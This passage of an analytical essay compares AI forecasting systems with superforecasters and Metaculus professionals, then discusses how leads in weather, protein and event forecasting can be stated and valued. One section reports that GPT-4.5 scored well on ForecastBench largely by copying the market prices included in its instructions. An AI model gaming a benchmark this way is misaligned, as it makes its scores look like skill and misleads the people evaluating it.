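Much of the criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, objects that AI systems improve every month while the human score dates from 2024. Superforecasters might do better today, partly because they could use AI themselves. The dataset questions were also new to the human panel, whereas developers can now study the templates and data sources and tune their systems to them.

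The institute accepts that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and only new human forecasts can show how today's superforecasters would do.

Because developers enter many systems, one could also rank above the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent 10% chance of ranking above them, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment points out that three of them had dropped back by mid-April.

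Seventeen submissions are harder to explain in this way than four. But the 17 results aren't independent. One company, Torchcast, submitted the top three, and all 17 are compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every system looks better as a result.

Superforecasters have also objected that many questions reward access to data more than judgement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this objection from a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. An AI system can look up the history of every data series much faster than a person. The institute agrees that this may favour AI on dataset questions, so it regards market questions as the better test of judgement. But Good Judgment found market questions that are just as easy to research, such as whether July 2026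 would be the warmest July on record.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville had thought that AI systems lacked the judgement to compete with the best people, but he changes his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He argues that people often use judgement in place of research that would take them too long. To answer a single question, an AI agent built by Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. Relying on a database doesn't make a forecast less accurate, but it is unclear how well such systems do when there is little to look up, and ForecastBench has few resolved questions of that kind.

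A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the comparison is unfair to AI. The human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member, while each AI system competes alone. However, the leading AI systems, such as xAI's and Cassi's, also combine several forecasts. Good Judgment thinks the crowd was too small. It normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had, and lets them work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 panel could discuss its forecasts for a few days but could not follow a question for months.

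### Matching the market and beating it

Prediction markets are accurate, so a forecaster can get a good score on market questions by repeating the price. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the market says 70%. Someone who copies the market gets an expected Brier score of 0.17, close to the best possible 0.16, but adds no information to the price. A forecaster who reached 70% without seeing the price would get the same score, but her forecast would show skill, and she could do the same for a question that has no market.

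GPT-4.5, the best AI forecaster in October 2025, mostly copied the market prices included in its instructions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price it was shown on every market question would have had a Brier Index of 70.9% in August 2026. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better. The institute's own test models scored 51.5% without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1% with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

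The superforecasters and Cassi's system were 4.7 and 5.7 points above the copying score, so they seem to have done more than copy. As a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is about ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw and slightly more accurate. After correction for the number of tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

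The correction is needed because some forecasters will look better than the market by luck. On an uncorrected test, 437 of the 527 were clearly worse than the market, and the other 90 might have been as good. A forecaster who is only as good as the market will appear significantly better in 2.5% of such tests, so we would expect about two of the 90 to do so by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that did.

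Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be considered separately, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested alone, Cassi's system beats the market with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters beat it with a p-value of 0.017. The argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it had already ranked first on many of the same questions, so the selection still lowers its p-value.

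A forecaster can be good without beating the market, and many of these questions left little room to beat it. Half of them had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 3% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, her Brier score can be only 0.0009 better than the market's.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market in forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based figures. The company says Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but if the market probability was 92%, the difference in Brier score is only 0.006, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

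*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It finds that leading language models added almost no information beyond the market price and that newer models did no better, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But the superforecaster figure comes from a single round, and the preprint appeared in June, before Cassi's latest system joined the leaderboard.

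### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

Metaculus doesn't need old human scores or an adjustment for difficulty, because its professional forecasters, or Pros, answer the same questions as the AI programs, or bots, in the same season. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the 2026 spring tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

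The main comparison is between a team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots. The bots were chosen because they did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. When many bots are tried, some will score well by luck, but a bot that was lucky on those questions is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the 99 the Pros did answer. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

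Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, on which zero means that the teams were equally accurate and a negative number means that the Pros were better. If an event happens after the Pros gave it 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20 on that question. These are the averages:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
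| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The Pros won every season, although their lead in the fourth quarter of 2024 could have been luck. Metaculus saw no sign up to mid-2025 that the bots were catching up, but by spring 2026 the bots had almost closed the gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The table's confidence interval for that season is an estimate from this p-value, and it is wide enough that either team could really have been somewhat better.

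Individual Pros are still ahead of individual bots, but by less than before. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In the summer only four did, and the Pros' share of the top ten places fell from nine to six. Combining forecasts helped the bots in the spring, when the ten bots together scored −1.3 against the Pro team and the best single bot scored −4.5. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

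In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones. Metaculus cautions that the samples are small, with only 21 numerical questions.

AI systems have had more eye-catching results in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament in which bots compete alongside people. On 20 August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI matches the best human forecasters.

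### Why the two comparisons can disagree

In 2025, ForecastBench results suggested that the gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters was small and steadily shrinking, while the Pros' lead over bots on Metaculus was growing. The results differed partly because the two projects tested different AI systems. The ForecastBench trend followed the best language models, some of which could copy a market price, while the Metaculus bots competed against Pros whose forecasts they couldn't see.

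Forecasting performance still depends heavily on the choice of AI system. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a well-known Metaculus chart that showed AI far below the Pros in May 2026. He points out that it covers only off-the-shelf models such as GPT and Claude, not the specialised systems built around them. Metaculus also enters off-the-shelf models in its tournaments, and has given them a news search and much the same instructions since 2024. At least one always reached the top ten before 2026, but in spring 2026 none did, and only one made the top 20. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

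Cassi's bot scored lower than all ten Pros in the spring Metaculus tournament, a few months before its system drew level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The two results don't contradict each other, because the company improved its system in the meantime and its Metaculus score has a wide margin of error. The two comparisons also measured different skills. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. Half are about data series, and entrants see the market price for the rest, so a system that is good at looking up data and adjusting a market price would do better there than on Metaculus.

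The scoring rules also penalize confident mistakes differently. Suppose a bot gives 1% to an event that the Pros put at 10%, and the event happens. The bot's Brier score on that question is 0.98 and the Pros' is 0.81, a ratio of 1.2. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, the bot scores −230 against the Pros. One such mistake among 99 questions lowers its average by 2.3 points, which is more than the gap between the teams in either season of 2026.

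### Questions that neither comparison covers

Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters. They were working on a new test.

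Comparing people with AI also doesn't reveal errors they share. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one by November. Anyone who said 5% got a Brier score of 0.90 on that question, but the gap between people and AI stayed the same because both made the same mistake.

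## In what units can a lead over humans be stated?

In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's four-day forecasts of storm positions in the eastern Pacific missed by 78 nautical miles on average. Google DeepMind's model missed by 57. That lead can look modest or enormous depending on how we state it:

| Way of stating the lead | DeepMind's lead over the forecasters | What we need besides the two scores |
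|---|---|---|
| Difference in error | 21 miles | Nothing |
| Ratio of errors | 27% lower | A scale on which zero means a perfect forecast |
| Share of the removable error removed | Somewhere between 27% and 100% | The lowest error anyone could reach |
| Lead time gained | About 20 hours | The forecasters' errors at shorter lead times |
| Years of past progress | About 7 years | The rate at which forecasts used to improve |

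### Differences and ratios

In all three fields, a lead can be stated as a difference in error, in points of GDT_TS for protein structures, miles or degrees for weather, and points of Brier score for forecasting questions. This treats every point as equal. In Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said that on moderately difficult proteins in 2020, the best of the other teams typically scored 75 and AlphaFold about 90, a lead of 15 points. A rise from 75 to 90 means placing the atoms more precisely in a fold that was already right, while an equal rise from 40 to 55 usually means going from a wrong fold to a right one.

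We also can't compare 15 points of GDT_TS with 21 miles. A ratio removes the units, since 27% is the same in miles and kilometres, but it needs a scale where zero means no error. On GDT_TS a perfect score is 100, so the same AlphaFold lead can be described as a score 20% higher than the other teams' or a distance from 100 that was 60% smaller.

A percentage lead also depends on whether errors are squared, as they are in the Brier score. Suppose human forecasters of world events have a Brier score of 0.081 and an AI has 0.071. The AI's score is 12% lower, but its square root is only 6% lower.

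On ForecastBench, the ratio between two scores can change even when no forecaster changes a forecast. Bastani and colleagues described GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 as 25% worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Those scores include the average difficulty of all the questions. If that average rose by 0.03, the scores would be 0.131 and 0.111, and GPT-4.5 would be only 18% worse, though the difference would still be 0.02. So ratios make sense for hurricane track errors, where zero miles is a perfect forecast, but not for difficulty-adjusted Brier scores.

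### How much of the error could anyone have removed?

Since no forecaster can get rid of all error, it seems fairer to ask how much of the *removable* error the AI has removed:

share removed = (human error − AI error) ÷ (human error − lowest possible error)

Here is the invented AI again, with its score of 0.071 against 0.081 for people:

| Lowest possible score | Removable error in the human score | Share the AI has removed |
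|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.031 | 32% |
| 0.06 | 0.021 | 48% |
| 0.07 | 0.011 | 91% |

The AI may have closed a small part of the gap between humans and the floor or almost all of it, depending on where the floor is, which nobody knows. Luck also has a large effect on this share when the floor is close to the AI's score. If the floor is 0.07 and the AI's long-run score is 0.073, the share falls from 91% to 73%, and real scores are uncertain by more than the change in score that causes this drop.

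Bastani and colleagues made a similar calculation, starting from the score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. By their figures, the superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. These percentages assume that a perfect score of 0 is possible. If the best possible score were 0.06, they would be 89% and 78%.

Estimates of the limit for proteins disagree. If the limit is a GDT_TS of about 90, as CASP's organisers expected, AlphaFold removed all of the removable error when it scored 90 on Moult's moderately difficult proteins. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, puts experimental accuracy above 95. With a limit of 95, AlphaFold removed 75% of the removable error.

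This unit works best for weather, because researchers have estimated the lowest achievable error, at roughly 65–80% below the five-day forecast errors of 2016. If that range still applied to ECMWF's physics-based model in 2025, an AI model with 10% lower errors had removed about 13–15% of the removable error. This is a lead over another computer model, though, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for human forecasters.

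### Lead time gained

Suppose an old system's position error is 200 km five days ahead and 250 km six days ahead, while a new system's error is 200 km six days ahead. Someone who can tolerate an error of 200 km now gets a good enough forecast six days ahead instead of five, so the new system has gained a day.

Meteorologists often say that forecasts gain a day per decade. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) gives this rate for forecasts three to ten days ahead, and notes that the six-day forecast was as accurate as the five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. *50 years of ECMWF*, by Florence Rabier, shows the same rate over two decades, as the seven-day forecast of 2020 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2000.

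The rate is accurate as a long-run average, but progress was uneven. Simmons and Hollingsworth found in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* that a gain of one day had taken about a decade in the northern hemisphere and about three years in the southern.

ECMWF tracks its progress partly in days. One of its main scores is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation falls below 0.8. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI models are about a third of a day ahead of the physics-based IFS, which is ahead of other centres' models by about as much. In forecasting tropical cyclone positions, the AI is half a day ahead.

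The faster forecast errors grow, the fewer hours of lead time a given percentage improvement adds. For rain, Haiden and Chevallier equate a 10% improvement with half a day to a full day. If errors double every two days, a 10% improvement adds only about seven hours.

The 20-hour lead in the hurricane example is calculated the same way. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast's error was 53 miles at three days and 78 at four. If the error grew steadily between those points, it reached 57 miles, DeepMind's four-day error, at about 76 hours, which is 20 hours short of four days. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day error was 18% lower than the forecasters', equivalent to a lead of about 11 hours.

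Developers often report larger gains in lead time, but against other baselines. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gain of 1.5 days on five-day tracks, or 140 km, over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The official forecast is harder to beat, because forecasters can combine that ensemble with everything else they have.

Counting in days can also make progress hard to see. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the largest improvement in skill in over a decade, following an upgrade in late 2024. Yet Haiden and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the lead time at which the correlation falls below 0.8. Year-to-year variation masked any gain, and the single forecast had improved less than the ensemble.

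Protein structures have no lead time, so this unit can't be used for them. It could work for some world events. Some ForecastBench questions are repeated for several dates, so we could check whether an AI's forecasts of a share price a month ahead are as good as people's forecasts a week ahead. But for many events the error doesn't grow steadily with lead time. For example, a court ruling may be nearly as hard to predict a day before as a month before.

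### Years of past progress

Dividing a lead by the usual yearly improvement converts it to years. Atlantic hurricane forecasts gained at least three days of lead time between 1990 and 2016. At that rate, a 20-hour lead equals about seven years of progress. The estimate is rough because it applies an Atlantic rate to Pacific storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) similarly equates an extra day of cyclone forecasting with a decade of meteorological progress.

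The Forecasting Research Institute converts gaps in Brier score into time. In January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a year later a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, an improvement of 0.015. Bastani and colleagues therefore called the remaining gap about one year of progress. By the same conversion, the invented AI's lead of 0.010 over people would equal eight months of progress.

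How many months of progress a gap represents depends on which rate of improvement we use. In October 2025 the institute measured yearly improvements of 0.020 on dataset questions, 0.015 on market questions, and 0.036 on market questions when the models got neither the market price nor any tools. At those rates, a gap of 0.02 equals 12, 16 and 7 months of progress, respectively.

All of these figures assume that the trend is a straight line. If there is a floor, it can't stay straight forever. Suppose AI improves by 0.016 in the first year, but each later year brings half the improvement of the year before:

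| Gap to close | Time at a steady 0.016 a year | Time if each year's gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.024 | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.030 | 1.9 years | 4 years |
| 0.032 | 2 years | Never |

Bastani and colleagues warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close. AI systems closed it in July 2026, before even the institute's first projected date of November 2026.

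A lead in months also goes out of date quickly. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated the strength of specialised AI forecasters by extending the trend for ordinary models and adding nine months. He noted that the nine-month figure was about nine months old.

Protein prediction is the worst field for this unit because its progress came in jumps. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one round, based on the average gain between 2012 and 2016. Scores had hardly moved in the roughly ten years before 2012, and at that pace the same advance would have taken many decades.

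AlQuraishi also estimated that if the new trend continued, the average GDT_TS for the hardest proteins would reach about 85 in four years, though he saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas. AlphaFold2 reached that level in two years.

### What a better score is worth to someone

None of these units measures how useful a lead is. Meteorologists study usefulness with the *cost-loss model*, and *GenCast* (2023), the paper on the AI model of that name, uses it to judge forecasts of severe weather. A user can pay C to protect herself against bad weather. If she doesn't pay and bad weather comes, she loses L. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs her p × L on average, so she should pay when p is greater than C/L.

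Suppose two fruit growers would each lose $10,000 to a frost. Anna can protect her trees for $2,000 a night, so she should do it when the chance of frost is above 20%. Ben's protection costs $3,000, so his threshold is 30%. They switch to a better forecast, which gives the true chance:

| | Old forecast | Better forecast | Brier score improves by | Anna saves | Ben saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
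| Monday | 35% | 25% | 0.01 | $0 | $500 |
| Tuesday | 25% | 15% | 0.01 | $500 | $0 |

On Monday, Anna protects her trees whichever forecast she uses, so the better one saves her nothing. On Tuesday, she would have spent $2,000 using the old forecast to avoid an average loss of $1,500. The better forecast changes her decision, which saves her $500 on average. For Ben, the better forecast saves money on Monday but not on Tuesday.

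The expected Brier score improves by 0.01 on both nights. That would be a fair measure of the benefit if users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the average saving across users would then be $50 on either night. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) cites the general result that a Brier skill score equals a forecast's overall value to users only when their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly in this way.

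Real users are not spread evenly across the possible ratios of protection cost to damage. *GenCast* focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather, because protection usually costs little compared with the damage it prevents. A household with storm shutters, for example, might want to close them at a 3% chance of a hurricane. A better forecast that lowers the chance from 5% to 1% lets that household leave the shutters open, while one that lowers it from 60% to 50% doesn't change its decision.

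To compare forecasts for a particular user, researchers calculate the *relative economic value*, which is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one. Suppose Anna faces 100 nights, ten of them with frost. Without a forecast, her best policy is never to protect, which costs her $100,000. With a perfect forecast, she protects on the ten frost nights and pays $20,000. With a real forecast, she protects on 12 nights, including eight of the frosts. She pays $24,000 for protection and loses $20,000 to the other two frosts. She saves $56,000 out of a possible $80,000, so the value is 70%. Like a skill score, this measure compares the forecast with a perfect one, which may be impossible to achieve.

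The value can differ greatly between users of the same system. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) looked at unusually high and low values of common weather variables. One day ahead, its single forecast helped only users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while its ensemble helped users with ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. The household with the shutters would gain nothing from the single forecast, even if its average error were very low.

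Similarly, AlQuraishi notes that biologists often care about a small region of a protein, such as the few atoms that carry out an enzyme's reaction, and that a score for the whole protein dilutes errors there. A gain of two points in GDT_TS may not help a chemist who needs those atoms in the right place.

### Does a lead in one field show general ability?

The case that a lead over humans indicates broader ability is strongest for forecasting world events. Bastani and colleagues consider forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence because it combines gathering data, reasoning about causes, thinking in probabilities and synthesizing information. A system that did all of this better than the best people would probably be good at many other things.

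A lead also shows that the best people were not close to the limit. Hurricane forecasters have decades of experience and some of the best tools in the world, yet an AI's four-day forecast error in the eastern Pacific was a quarter lower than theirs. It would be surprising if people were close to the limit in every field where nobody can measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly treats superforecasters as a reference point in its own benchmark and says AI may go beyond them.

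But much of the lead may come from the kind of task. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data, more than any forecaster could absorb, and the model can only forecast weather. AlphaFold is just as specialised. Even when the task is forecasting world events, the questions drawn from datasets may suit machines. In its summary of a survey of experts and superforecasters, which Good Judgment quotes, the institute calls the significance of AI passing top forecasters "debated".

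There is also a selection effect, because the kind of real-world data that lets us measure leads in these fields can be used to train AI systems. Developers can use millions of past weather measurements, for example, for both training and testing. Nothing comparable exists for running a company or negotiating a treaty, so AI's lead in weather forecasting is a poor guide to how it compares with people at those tasks.

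A lead over humans at forecasting world events would probably be better evidence of general ability than a lead on proteins or weather, because the top systems for forecasting world events rely on general-purpose language models. But those systems have only matched people so far, and general-purpose agents are still well behind specialised programs at predicting protein structures.

General-purpose AI can also build specialised tools. For example, a coding agent built the correction for ECMWF's hurricane intensity forecasts. Doing this in one unfamiliar field after another would be much stronger evidence of general ability than a record low error in any single field.
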